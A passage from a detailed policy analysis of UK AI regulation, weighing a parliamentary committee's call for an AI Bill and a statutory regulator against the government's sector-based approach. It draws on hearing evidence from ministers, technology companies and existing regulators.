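According to Rijo, the committee wants the Bill to give full effect to the Framework Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the European Union. The UK signed the treaty in September 2024, but countries are bound by it only once they ratify it. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the committee, noted in February 2026 that no signatory had yet ratified it.

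Parts of the Convention resemble the committee's proposals. It requires countries to identify, reduce and monitor the risks that AI poses to human rights, with measures that match how serious and likely those risks are. It also requires them to consider whether to ban certain uses, although it does not list any. It therefore supports risk tiers in general terms, but leaves each country to decide how many tiers to have and whether any systems should need prior approval.

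Article 26 requires each country to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance with the Convention. These must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. If a country chooses several, it must take steps to help them co-operate.

A single regulator, as the committee proposed, would therefore be one way to meet Article 26, but the treaty does not require one. The UK could instead designate existing bodies such as the EHRC and the ICO, though it would have to show that they were strong enough. This might be hard for the EHRC, given its weaker enforcement powers under the Human Rights Act. AISI would be an unlikely choice because it is part of the government.

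The regulators did not expect ratification to change much. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Convention brought together existing human rights standards and did not, as she understood it, create new regulatory powers. Breeze added that governments had fairly broad discretion over how to apply it. Malcolm said it would not materially change the ICO's powers, although the ICO would want any oversight body to keep its independence.

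The regulators' answers are consistent with how treaties work in the UK. A treaty does not change domestic law unless Parliament passes an Act to give effect to it, so ratification alone could not let the ICO block a product. The answers are a good reason not to expect much from ratification alone, but they do not count against the AI Bill, which would give the committee's regulator its powers.

The largest uncertainty is about private companies. The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each country must address the risks, but it can either apply the Convention's own principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice.

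When Swayne asked how the government would extend its obligations to the whole private sector, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers were still working out how to fit their commitments into a system that mostly regulates by sector. Narayan said it was "still an open question" whether the scope would expand as Swayne described. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to putting the Convention into effect, but said the work was extensive.

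The committee's Bill would place human rights duties directly on private developers and deployers. Without it, a government that wanted to do little could tell the Council of Europe that equality law, data protection law and the Online Safety Act were its appropriate measures for private companies, leaving employers and software companies with much the same duties as now.

### An example: software that flags workers for discipline

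One harm reported to the committee was AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. For example, a private parcel company might buy software that records how fast each warehouse worker scans packages and how long she spends away from her station. Every week, the software sends managers a list of workers to consider for discipline. If a worker with diabetes takes extra breaks to check her blood sugar, the software might flag her as unproductive, and her manager might give her a written warning.

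The committee's summary does not assign this software to a tier. Its high-risk status in this example is an assumption, but a plausible one, because the software can lead to people losing their jobs and the EU Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. A small change to the product could alter its classification. It could fall under the ban on emotional inference if it also guessed workers' moods from their voices, and it might be low-risk if it only recorded when they arrived and left.

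*Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* (Gillham, Pati and Alam, 2026) identifies data protection, employment and equality law as the existing framework for monitoring at work. None of them places a general duty on the developer to test the software for fairness before selling it. The parcel company would very probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data it uses. It would have to consult the ICO if it found a high risk that it could not reduce. The company might do all this conscientiously and still not know how the software treats disabled workers, because only the developer has the test results.

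Under the committee's proposal, both companies would have to carry out due diligence. The developer might have to compare how often the software flags disabled and non-disabled workers, and the parcel company might have to check whether managers could record a medical reason for a break. The regulator would then have to approve the software before the developer supplied it, and perhaps again before the parcel company switched it on. An examiner who asked about medical breaks could have spotted the problem before the software was used.

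The parcel company must already tell its staff how it uses their personal data, but a worker may not learn from a general notice about "performance monitoring" that software flagged her. The safeguards for solely automated decisions would not help her if her manager properly considered the case before issuing the warning. The committee's disclosure duty would require the company to say that it uses AI and what for. She could then ask her manager why the software had flagged her.

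Workplace law may change before any AI Bill arrives. TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* describes a government consultation on workplace monitoring, including keystroke logging, productivity scores and software that manages staff. The government asked whether employers needed guidance, a formal code of practice or new law, and the consultation closed on 30 September 2026. A duty to consult workers would give the warehouse staff a chance to mention medical breaks before the software went into use. It would have less effect on the developer's testing, because the duty would fall on employers.

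The worker can currently raise a grievance with her employer, complain to the ICO about the use of her data, or bring a disability discrimination claim to an employment tribunal. The tribunal offers the strongest remedy, because employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers and it can award compensation. The EHRC could take up the case but does not have to. Under the proposal, she could also take her concern to the new regulator. That would help her colleagues if it led the regulator to investigate the software, but she would probably still need the tribunal for compensation.

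The two systems differ most clearly in their penalties. Today the parcel company pays any compensation the tribunal awards, and the ICO can fine it if it has misused personal data. The developer may escape both, unless it broke data protection law itself or its contract makes it share the cost. The new regulator could punish the developer for poor testing and the parcel company for ignoring the software's effects on its staff. It could also withdraw the software, which, unlike compensating one worker, would protect workers at every other company that uses it.

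### What remains undecided

In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners and experts told the Prime Minister that the committee had set out "a clear blueprint". That fairly describes the duties on companies, but the design of the regulator is much less complete, and the committee's summary leaves several practical questions open.

The summary gives no budget or staff numbers, and does not say whether taxpayers or AI companies would pay for the regulator. Funding matters more when products need approval before release. A regulator that enforces rules after release can choose which cases to pursue, but one that approves products must deal with every application, so a staff shortage would lead to delays or careless approvals.

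In its summary, the committee also calls for strong sanctions but does not set a maximum fine. Existing laws set very different limits. The highest fine under the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, while the Online Safety Act allows up to 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. For a company with £10 billion in turnover, all of it qualifying, those limits would be £400 million and £1 billion. Fines based on turnover do not suit police forces or government departments, so the Bill would need other sanctions for public bodies, such as orders to stop using a system.

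Companies would want a right to appeal against penalties and refusals of approval. Parliament could let a tribunal reconsider the whole decision, as with ICO fines, or limit it to checking whether the regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, as with Ofcom's online safety decisions. A full appeal offers companies more protection but can take longer. The Bill would also have to say whether the people affected could challenge an approval. In the warehouse example, a trade union might want to argue that the regulator had overlooked disabled workers.

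Someone must also decide which tier a system belongs in. If developers classify their own products, some will be tempted to call them low-risk to avoid the heavier duties. If the regulator classifies everything, it will have to review a very large number of harmless products. The Bill would also need a rule for systems already in use, because if these all needed approval immediately, thousands of organisations could be breaking the law on its first day.

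Foreign developers may be the hardest problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament can still set conditions for selling to British customers, as it has done for foreign social media companies under the Online Safety Act, and the regulator could order British deployers to stop using a product if its developer refused to comply.

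The ban on developing very powerful AI is harder to enforce abroad. A British regulator could stop a company from offering such a system in the UK, but it could not stop the company from building one in California. If the system escaped human control, keeping it off the British market would give people in the UK little protection, so the UK would need other countries to agree to similar limits. The committee wants the government to work with other countries on shared risks and consistent standards, but the regulator could not secure such an agreement alone.

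## The case for keeping the present system: ministers and technology companies

Ministers have not replied to the committee's report, so the fullest account of their case predates it. Kanishka Narayan, a Labour minister defending a system that the Conservatives had designed, gave that account on 25 February 2026, at a hearing transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that the UK already has most of the rules it needs, and should put its effort into applying them well and fixing them where they fail. He did not argue that AI deserves fewer rules than other technologies.

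### Why ministers prefer to build on existing law

Narayan told the committee that organisations have the same legal responsibilities whether they use AI or an older statistical method such as linear regression, which fits a line through past data to make predictions. One employer might use a neural network to assess applicants, and another a spreadsheet that adds up points. If both reject women twice as often as equally qualified men, the women lose the same chance of a job and have the same claim under the Equality Act. A law on AI might cover only the first employer, which would give software companies a reason to insist that their products were not AI.

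At the hearing, Lord Murray of Blidworth mentioned an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud, and that had produced discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or a linear regression. This helps his argument, because the public sector equality duty applied to the department either way. But Lord Murray also said that the government had learned of the problem because outside groups challenged it, so a duty that covers every technology still needs someone to check that departments comply.

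The committee objects that the law usually applies to AI too late, and that people often cannot see what has happened to them. It does not claim that AI is exempt. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who then chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, attended the hearing as a guest. She was willing to accept that AI was not radically new as a technology, but said its impacts were new, and Narayan agreed. A tribunal can read a points spreadsheet line by line, but it cannot read a foundation model that way.

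Narayan also argued that governments regulate better when they start from a specific harm. General rules for "AI" have to suit a spam filter, a diagnostic tool and a chatbot, but when the aim is to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse material, Parliament can define the offence, the offender and the penalty, as ministers had done. He also cited self-harm and suicide content, which the government had made a priority under the Online Safety Act. Platforms now have to look for such content instead of waiting for complaints.

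He thought other governments were moving the same way. He said that about 250 people met at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to discuss very long-term risks and opportunities, whereas the New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew 250,000, and ministers there talked about child safety and violence against women and girls.

The government's approach is to close gaps in the law once someone finds them. Narayan gave the example of chatbots outside the Online Safety Act, for which ministers had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill. Such powers let ministers extend the rules later without a new Act, so they can respond much faster than if they had to start with a Bill.

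His last argument was that fixed rules may not suit a technology that keeps changing. The EU's experience gives this some support, because the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for foundation models, and legislators had to add them later. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements into an Act, but a much weaker one against the committee's regulator, which would put the detail in codes that it could update.

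Lord Harper, who served in the government that designed the principles-based regime, made a different case for the present system in the Lords in June 2026. According to Hansard, he opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply the principles alongside their duties on growth and innovation. Existing regulators can see benefits as well as harms. A medicines regulator, for instance, sees patients whom a new diagnostic tool helps as well as those it harms. A body that dealt only with AI risks would take the blame for allowing harmful products but rarely for delaying useful ones. Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring the new regulator to consider benefits too, but fear of a scandal might outweigh that duty.

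### The AI Growth Lab and the capability fund

The government's main new idea for keeping rules up to date is the AI Growth Lab, a proposed "sandbox" covering the whole economy. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision while the authorities relax some of the rules. For example, a rule might require a qualified person to check certain documents, and a company might believe its software can check them as accurately. The lab might let the company try this with a limited number of customers for six months. Ministers would have evidence for changing the rule if the software made no more mistakes than people did, and they could end the trial before many people were affected if it did worse.

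The lab did not yet exist when Narayan gave evidence, and he said its design was uncertain. The government had just consulted on the lab, asking which protections should be "red lines" that no trial could cross. Narayan had in mind human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. Lord Alton, who was chairing, said he had been advised that human rights rules would stay in force in sandboxes, but he asked whether anyone would test the systems in the lab for risks to human rights. Narayan promised to write to the committee about the red lines once the design was complete.

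Lord Alton's question matters because a product can break a law that remains in force without anyone finding out. A company could test recruitment software in the lab for speed and accuracy without comparing the results for men and women, even though the Equality Act still applied. If the government required that comparison, the lab could produce the kind of evidence about developers' products that the committee says is missing, but only for companies that chose to apply.

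The lab is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the minister's case. He told the committee that the UK regulates AI mainly by sector, and that a rule should not depend on the technology. Yet the Growth Lab is specifically for AI and covers every sector. Ministers evidently accept that individual regulators cannot easily solve some AI problems alone, at least when a rule is holding a product back. The committee wants a cross-sector body for the opposite problem, when a product harms people because no rule stops it. There may be good reasons, such as cost, to support the lab and not the new body, but Narayan did not give them.

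The other new measure is an AI capability fund for regulators, which Narayan said the government had recently announced. It runs through the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to speed up the regulation of new technologies. Narayan also said Ofcom had greatly increased its hiring of machine learning engineers.

Skills of this kind would help the ICO work out how a recruitment product reaches its scores, but funding them would not give it the legal power to block the product. The fund therefore addresses the serious complaint that regulators do not understand AI, but not the complaint about their powers.

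### The missing gap analysis

Gaps in regulation can be closed as they appear only if someone is looking for them. In 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for a gap analysis, a systematic review of which AI harms no existing law or regulator covers. Onwurah told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Liz Kendall, then the Secretary of State, had since promised legislation to deal with any gaps. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had finished the analysis and what it had found.

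Narayan replied that he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" The government had looked at online safety, found one gap and acted on it. Onwurah asked for an example from any other field. Narayan said he talked to the public and to civil society groups and relied on the reviews that most regulatory regimes already carry out, but he did not name another gap. He also could not say whether every regulator had reviewed its own field for AI harms. When Onwurah suggested that he was confident about his own department but not about other sectors, he said, "I think that is right."

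The exchange damages the government's case more than anything else in the hearing. Narayan argued that the UK can regulate wherever it needs to, because ministers will notice where the law falls short. But he had shown only that they noticed in online safety, the field where they were most likely to do so. Bereaved parents met the Secretary of State and described what had happened to their children, and Narayan said their testimony was one reason he wanted to move quickly. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software may think she was simply not good enough, and neither she nor anyone else in her position will ask to meet a minister.

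Onwurah then asked who was responsible for ethical standards when government departments use AI. Narayan said that each department was responsible for its own, that the Government Digital Service shared common standards and a playbook, and that another minister oversaw public services. He did not know what powers the Service had to enforce those standards. The minister for AI could therefore speak confidently about chatbots but not about the benefits system, where a mistake can leave someone without money for food.

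The lack of a gap analysis does not mean that the law has large gaps. A careful review might find that existing regulators could deal with nearly everything and mostly lack staff. The uncertainty is also a problem for the committee, because it is hard to decide how large a new regulator should be, or what powers it needs, without knowing what existing regulators cannot do. A gap analysis would cost far less than a new public body, and both sides could use the results.

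Some of the material for a gap analysis already exists. The UK provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes a broad range of AI risks. A witness told the UK Parliament in October 2025 that the government had announced no plans to address that range. A gap analysis would also have to match each risk to a law and a regulator with the power to act. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, from access to models before release to protection for whistleblowers. Most of them concern powers over very advanced AI, so someone would still have to examine employment, welfare and policing.

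Narayan promised to write to the committee about several of these points, including whether other regulators had reviewed their gaps and what the Government Digital Service could enforce. Lord Alton asked for the letter within "the next week or so", because the committee was about to draft its report. On 19 March the committee published a letter Microsoft had sent after its own hearing, but the committee's list of correspondence for the inquiry then included nothing from Narayan. He may have replied later or in private.

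Narayan's promotion in July could help. His new post is partly in the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates work across government, so he is much better placed than he was in February to ask every department for a review.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta told the committee

At the Joint Committee on Human Rights' hearing with Microsoft and Meta (transcript also titled *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026), Lord Alton asked whether the UK's approach struck the right balance between innovation and human rights. Both companies praised the approach but asked for rather different things.

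Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, came closer to the government's position. He called the UK's approach "in some ways a global model", and liked that agencies that already understood a sector would enforce the rules there and that AISI was building technical expertise in testing. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked each witness for the two recommendations they most wanted in the committee's report, Sherman made two suggestions that would not require a new law: more joint work between governments and companies on technical ways to find and reduce risks, and encouragement for developers to train models on data that represents the whole population.

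Ginny Badanes, who runs a Microsoft programme on technology and society, said the UK had made "a sensible start". She asked the committee to recommend "interoperable risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems". Interoperable obligations are ones that fit with other countries' rules. She also asked for wider use of labels and watermarks that show when AI has produced an image or recording, and thought people should know when AI materially shapes a decision affecting their rights, such as one about a job.

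Badanes's requests overlap a good deal with the committee's proposals for risk tiers and a duty of disclosure. She did not ask for a new regulator, and nobody at the hearing asked either company directly whether it would oppose one. Microsoft's evidence is neither an endorsement of the committee's plan nor a defence of the present system, which has no general obligations of the kind she requested.

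The companies were less forthcoming about who should be liable when AI causes harm. Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be responsible if a model gives someone bad legal advice or manipulates a vulnerable person. Badanes said that responsibility should follow "meaningful control", which might lie with the developer, the deployer, the platform or a malicious user. Sherman said that a court would need to compare the parties and decide who was best placed to prevent the harm. He would not say what the law should be, which he thought was for Parliament to decide. Both views are close to the committee's own principle that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. The main difference is that Badanes and Sherman would leave responsibility to be decided case by case, which gives companies with large legal departments an advantage over claimants.

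Meta and Microsoft both wanted more consistent rules between countries. Sherman explained that Meta does not build one model for the UK and another for France, so differences between national rules are harder to handle for a model than for a service such as Instagram. Badanes admitted that companies of Microsoft's size would "figure it out", but she worried more that governments would put their effort into different sets of rules without reducing the risks they all cared about. This is a reason to make any British law fit with other countries' laws, but not a reason for or against legislating.

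Google's global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, had appeared alone on 21 January 2026. Members questioned Google about letting children turn off parental controls. The company later sent a long statement, and Lord Alton read out parts of it in February. Under a planned change, a supervised child would need a parent's approval before switching supervision off. Google had also begun testing age-estimation software in the United States.

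Google's planned change counts in favour of the present system because it required no new Act. It is unclear how much the committee's questions influenced the change. Even if they prompted it, MPs cannot question every company about every setting, and most users have no comparable way to get an answer.

All three companies would face new duties under the committee's Bill, so their praise for a system without those duties is weak evidence that it works. Microsoft's support for binding obligations carries more weight because the obligations would apply to Microsoft. But a large company can afford compliance costs that might keep a smaller competitor out of the market, so this support also needs to be treated with some caution.

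### Why a small developer wanted more oversight

People often cite small companies as a reason to keep regulation light. James Drayson, chief executive of Locai Labs, a London company whose chatbot competes with ChatGPT, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that the present framework was "not adequate". His company had raised only £1 million, but he described regulation as a way to build trust. He called the current situation the "Wild West" because each developer decides for itself which tests a model should pass before release.

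Drayson agreed with the government that regulating sector by sector was better than applying the same rules everywhere, because a customer service model and a health model carry different risks and need different experts. But he also wanted clearer rules and an independent body with excellent technical staff. It would have access to all the training data behind foundation models, look for bias, and act against companies that had used copyrighted work without paying. He therefore supported both specialist regulators for each sector and a central body for the models that all the sectors share, which ministers and the committee tend to present as alternatives.

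Locai's decision not to offer its chatbot to under-18s shows why a small company might want rules. No regulation required this, and the company loses customers that a competitor less worried about children can keep. A rule that applied to every company would remove the competitor's advantage.

Drayson has interests of his own. A body that inspected training data would burden OpenAI or Google more than Locai, which further trains open-source models built by others, including one from China, rather than training its own from scratch. However, if a regulator treated Locai as the developer of its chatbot and asked for all the training data, the company might have to explain that it had never seen most of it. The committee's Bill would need to say what a company in this position must do, or it could harm the small British developers that ministers want to encourage.

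The other two witnesses that day also favoured stronger rules. Kay Firth-Butterfield advises companies on responsible AI, and her clients have included insurers, banks and retailers that buy AI from others. She called for legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, wanted the law to require independent audits with full access to models and training data. When Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws asked whether developers of foundation models should have specific obligations to avoid risks to human rights, all three witnesses agreed. They are not a fair sample of business opinion, because the committee had invited them to discuss safety measures and Firth-Butterfield earns her living by helping companies adopt such measures. Their evidence does show that some small firms and corporate customers do not see regulation as a threat.

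### Would a regulator slow growth?

Narayan told the committee that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off, and that he was more interested in where they overlap. He did not himself say that a regulator would slow growth. When Peter Swallow, a Labour member, asked what the government could do to help British AI companies, the minister talked about investment, computing power and government contracts, but did not list light regulation among the remedies. He thought Britain had lost out in cloud computing over the previous 15 years, and accepted that the public sector had historically not bought enough from British companies.

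Others make the claim more directly, and it has a sound basis. Testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost money, and much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If they came to £100,000 for one product, Locai would have had to spend a tenth of all the money it had raised, while the sum would be trivial for Microsoft. Prior approval could cost a small company more through delay than through fees, because it has to pay its staff while it waits. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a foreign company has less to gain from meeting rules that apply only here.

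To keep these costs proportionate, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed risk tiers and said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026) that the law should not place unjustified burdens on businesses. The tiers would protect a company that makes a shopping assistant, but they would do little for a five-person company that makes recruitment software, because its product would probably count as high-risk regardless of the company's size. Parliament could offer such companies free advice or lower fees, but it could not excuse them from testing for discrimination without defeating the purpose of the law.

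The size of the effect on growth is much harder to estimate. Neither the minister nor the two companies that appeared on 25 February told the committee how much investment the UK would lose if it had a statutory regulator. Comparing the UK with the EU, which has an AI Act, is not yet a good test, because the EU is applying its Act in stages. The main duties for high-risk systems, which are the closest European equivalent to much of what the committee wants, do not apply yet. Investment figures for 2025 and 2026 could at most show how companies reacted to the prospect of those duties, and even that reaction would be hard to separate from the effects of differences in energy prices, access to capital and market size.

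One of the minister's examples suggests that investors will accept strict rules. He was proud that Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving technology, had just raised $1.5 billion, which he said was Europe's largest funding round of the year so far. Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI for which Parliament has legislated to require authorisation before use, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. One company is weak evidence, and Wayve's investors may have been thinking mostly of foreign markets. Still, the prospect of needing approval in the UK did not deter them, and a clear route to legal use may even have reassured them.

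Meta's experience with data protection supports a similar conclusion. The UK GDPR gives people a right to see the information a company holds about them. Sherman said Meta had built tools to comply with the law in the UK and some other places, and then offered them worldwide. The British rule did not lead the company to withdraw its services. A rule about how developers train a model might be more awkward, because Meta would have to change the model for everyone, add something for British users or keep it out of the UK. Sherman did not threaten to keep a model out of the UK.

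Supporters of regulation also argue that it can increase growth, because people will use AI more if they trust it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that none of its proposals "need compromise" the use of AI for growth where this is safe. In the Lords debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker said the choice between regulation and innovation was false, and that bad regulation was no reason to reject all regulation. Badanes said that trust had been critical to every wave of innovation in Microsoft's 50 years, and that strong regulatory frameworks would increase it. The government agrees, at least in principle, and the consultancy Handley Gill quotes its statement that the right regulatory regime "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy".

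Many people agree that regulation would encourage the use of AI by increasing trust in it, but they offer little evidence. Someone who wants AI regulated may still use a chatbot every day. Job applicants and benefit claimants usually have no choice about whether an organisation uses AI on them, so their distrust may not slow adoption. The argument is more convincing for the organisations that buy AI. A personnel manager who cannot test recruitment software, and knows that her company is liable if it discriminates, has a good reason not to buy it. She might buy it if a regulator had checked the developer's tests.

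A regulator might make AI more expensive to develop but easier to sell to cautious customers. The second effect could matter more to growth in the UK, which buys much of its AI from American companies, but nobody has measured either effect. The costs also vary across the committee's plan. An employer would spend very little on telling applicants that software had ranked them, so the risk to growth is a poor reason to reject that duty. It is a better reason to be careful about how many products need approval before use.

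### From the missed deadline to an international agreement

The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November 2026. In a letter published by Open Rights Group on 1 December, ten campaigners and academics told the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that the reply had still not appeared. They called for a Bill that would create an independent regulator, place duties on everyone from developers to deployers, and contain no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. They reminded Burnham of his promise at the Labour conference to be "clear-eyed" about the risks of AI.

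The campaigners feared that the government's silence reflected a habit of overlooking human rights, but there are more ordinary explanations. Governments often reply late to select committees, and this one had a new Prime Minister and had reorganised the department responsible for AI only in July. What earlier ministers wrote is better evidence of such a habit. Handley Gill found no mention of human rights in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for growth through AI, or in the official response to it. Privacy came up only in connection with a planned national library of public data.

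Burnham partly indicated the government's thinking in a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

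In February Narayan had welcomed a shift in international debate from remote dangers to harms that people already experience. Nine months later the Prime Minister's speech put the loss of human control at the centre of British policy. This change of emphasis brings the government closer to the committee on very powerful systems, although ministers had declined in September to support Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence. The change does much less for a worker whom software has flagged for discipline, since a human manager may be fully in control and still treat her unfairly.

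Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI Bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter. This order makes some sense for the most advanced models, because an agreement that included the American and Chinese governments could achieve far more than a British Act. Such an agreement might also avoid the conflicting national rules that Microsoft and Meta complained about.

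The reasoning is weaker for most of the uses that concern the committee. A British employer's recruitment software affects people in Britain, and Parliament does not need the G20's agreement to make the employer disclose it. The UK also has international principles in the Framework Convention, which it could ratify without waiting for the G20. If ministers wait for a second international agreement, they may not introduce a Bill until late 2027 or 2028, with a general election due by August 2029.

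## The existing regulators' case: more money and closer cooperation first

The government's approach depends on regulators that already have plenty of other work. Three weeks before Kanishka Narayan gave evidence, the committee asked Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC whether they could cope with AI and whether the UK needed a separate body for it. None asked for a statutory regulator or opposed one outright, and they differed most on what they lacked.

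### Their answers on a single regulator

Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which earn a lot of money and help many people but can also do great damage, and said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that whether AI needs its own regulator depends on which older technology it most resembles. He said that if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, it makes sense to leave it to the regulators of the sectors where its effects are most serious, but if it is closer to a drug, it may need its own. Breeze did not choose between the two and called the question "a very live debate". He said Ofcom had a good grasp of AI in its own sectors, and he wanted any co-ordinating body to delegate to Ofcom whatever fell within its expertise.

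Each comparison fits some kinds of AI. Recruitment software has one purpose, much as a drug does, while a foundation model has many. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC made a similar point, saying that AI "is not one thing".

Stephenson also said the idea of a single regulator was still being debated, but that the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work, and respond quickly when they find gaps. She accepted that some fields might need more regulation. She thought healthcare was well covered but social security was not, and mentioned HMRC's mistaken decisions about child benefit.

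William Malcolm of the ICO gave no opinion on a single regulator at the hearing. He said the ICO had enough power to act when an organisation mishandled personal data, but accepted there were "open questions around foundation models". Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* therefore goes too far in reporting that the regulators favoured a co-ordinating body over a "super-regulator". Breeze said only what Ofcom would want if such a body existed, and Stephenson asked for help working together, which need not involve a new body.

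Regulators have an interest in keeping their remits and enlarging their budgets, so they are unlikely to argue for their own replacement. In 2024, the main regulators told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they were "well-placed" to respond to AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Their admissions in 2026 about what they could not do are more useful evidence, because the regulators had less to gain from making them.

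Breeze described two limits on Ofcom's powers that extra money would not change. He first said that he could not immediately think of an issue that all three regulators missed. But when Peter Swallow asked about disinformation, he said Ofcom had no power over it where it was legal and did not harm children, and he knew of no other UK organisation that did. Parliament had deliberately left such disinformation out of the Online Safety Act. Breeze also said that Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", where developers build models, and so found AISI's work there very helpful.

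### Who is short of money and staff

The EHRC has the strongest case for more money. Its budget was £17.1 million in 2012, which Stephenson said was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. It was still £17.1 million in February 2026, although she expected a small cost-of-living increase for 2026–27. By then the EHRC had taken on more duties, such as those on gender pay gap reporting.

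Stephenson described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years, which is a cut in real terms because the EHRC's cash budget stayed at £17.1 million a year. If her percentage is right, the EHRC would need about £26.3 million a year to restore its original spending power, or £9.2 million more than it gets. By comparison, in 2024 ministers offered £10 million in total to build up AI skills across all the regulators.

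Well before the committee's hearing, the EHRC complained in an update on its approach that it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it wished (reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*). It argued that strong regulation was essential to avoid a repeat of the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers because of faulty accounting software. In response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the government's spending review, but Stephenson said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

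She told the committee that the EHRC's difficulty in tackling biased AI was "less about powers" than about capacity, at least under the Equality Act. The EHRC can already demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. With more money it would examine AI in social security and criminal justice more closely, and help other regulators to understand equality law. The thirteen regulators' AI plans cover social security and criminal justice least well, so the money would strengthen weak parts of the present system. It would still be useful if Parliament later created the regulator the committee proposes.

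Ofcom is much better equipped. Breeze said it had about 100 technology experts, around 60 of whom specialised in AI and machine learning, and that the pace of change was a challenge Ofcom was "resourced to meet". BABL AI's *Ofcom Unveils AI Strategy to Boost Innovation and Safeguard Consumers* gives almost the same numbers from Ofcom's 2025 strategy. Narayan's claim that Ofcom had greatly increased its hiring of machine learning engineers may be true of earlier years, but any growth in their number between that strategy and the hearing was too small to show in these rounded figures.

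Ofcom's workload has been growing too. Breeze estimated that Ofcom regulates 150,000 online services, or 2,500 for each AI specialist, though most of the services need little attention. In its strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) said it was preparing for new powers under two recent Acts, one on crime and policing and the other on schools and children's wellbeing, though ministers still had to make the detailed regulations. A Bill then before Parliament would also give Ofcom responsibilities for data centres.

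Part of the difference between the regulators comes from their funding. Ofcom gets most of its income from the industries it regulates, and the ICO from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data. The EHRC depends on a government grant. Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more money, but worked within its budget by choosing the cases where it could have most effect. The argument for more money therefore applies mainly to the EHRC, and ministers could act on it without a new law.

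### The ICO's new powers

The Data (Use and Access) Act lets the ICO demand technical reports and compel witnesses, which should make AI easier to investigate. An outside expert writes each report, and the company under investigation pays for it. Malcolm said the power to compel witnesses was new to the ICO, though Ofcom already had a similar one.

Suppose the ICO suspects that recruitment software draws unfair conclusions from applicants' personal data. It could order the developer to pay a specialist to test the software on different groups and report the results, and then question the engineer who decided how to train it. If the engineer said that nobody had checked for bias, the ICO would have evidence it was unlikely to find in a policy document. Malcolm said such reports would let the ICO "look under the hood" of AI systems.

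The reports also ease the shortage of experts, because the company pays for work that the ICO's own staff would otherwise do. The ICO still needs people who can ask the right questions and notice a weak test, especially when the company is paying the expert. Neither power extends the ICO's remit beyond personal data. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products, the developer may not have broken any data protection rule.

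Powers also do little good if a regulator rarely uses them. In Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), campaigners, academics and lawyers complained to Dame Chi Onwurah of a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO. They cited its decision not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence after a leak of data about Afghans who had asked to move to the UK. The signatories wanted Onwurah's committee to open an inquiry, so their letter gives only one side, and it concerns data protection in general. But Malcolm's own evidence also raises doubts about enforcement. He thought the law set the right standard of transparency, but said companies varied in how much they disclosed about building their models. If the standard is right and companies are missing it, the obvious remedy is more enforcement.

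### How the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum works

The regulators work together on AI mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in April 2021. The DRCF calls itself "connective tissue" between its members and tries to stop them from duplicating one another's work.

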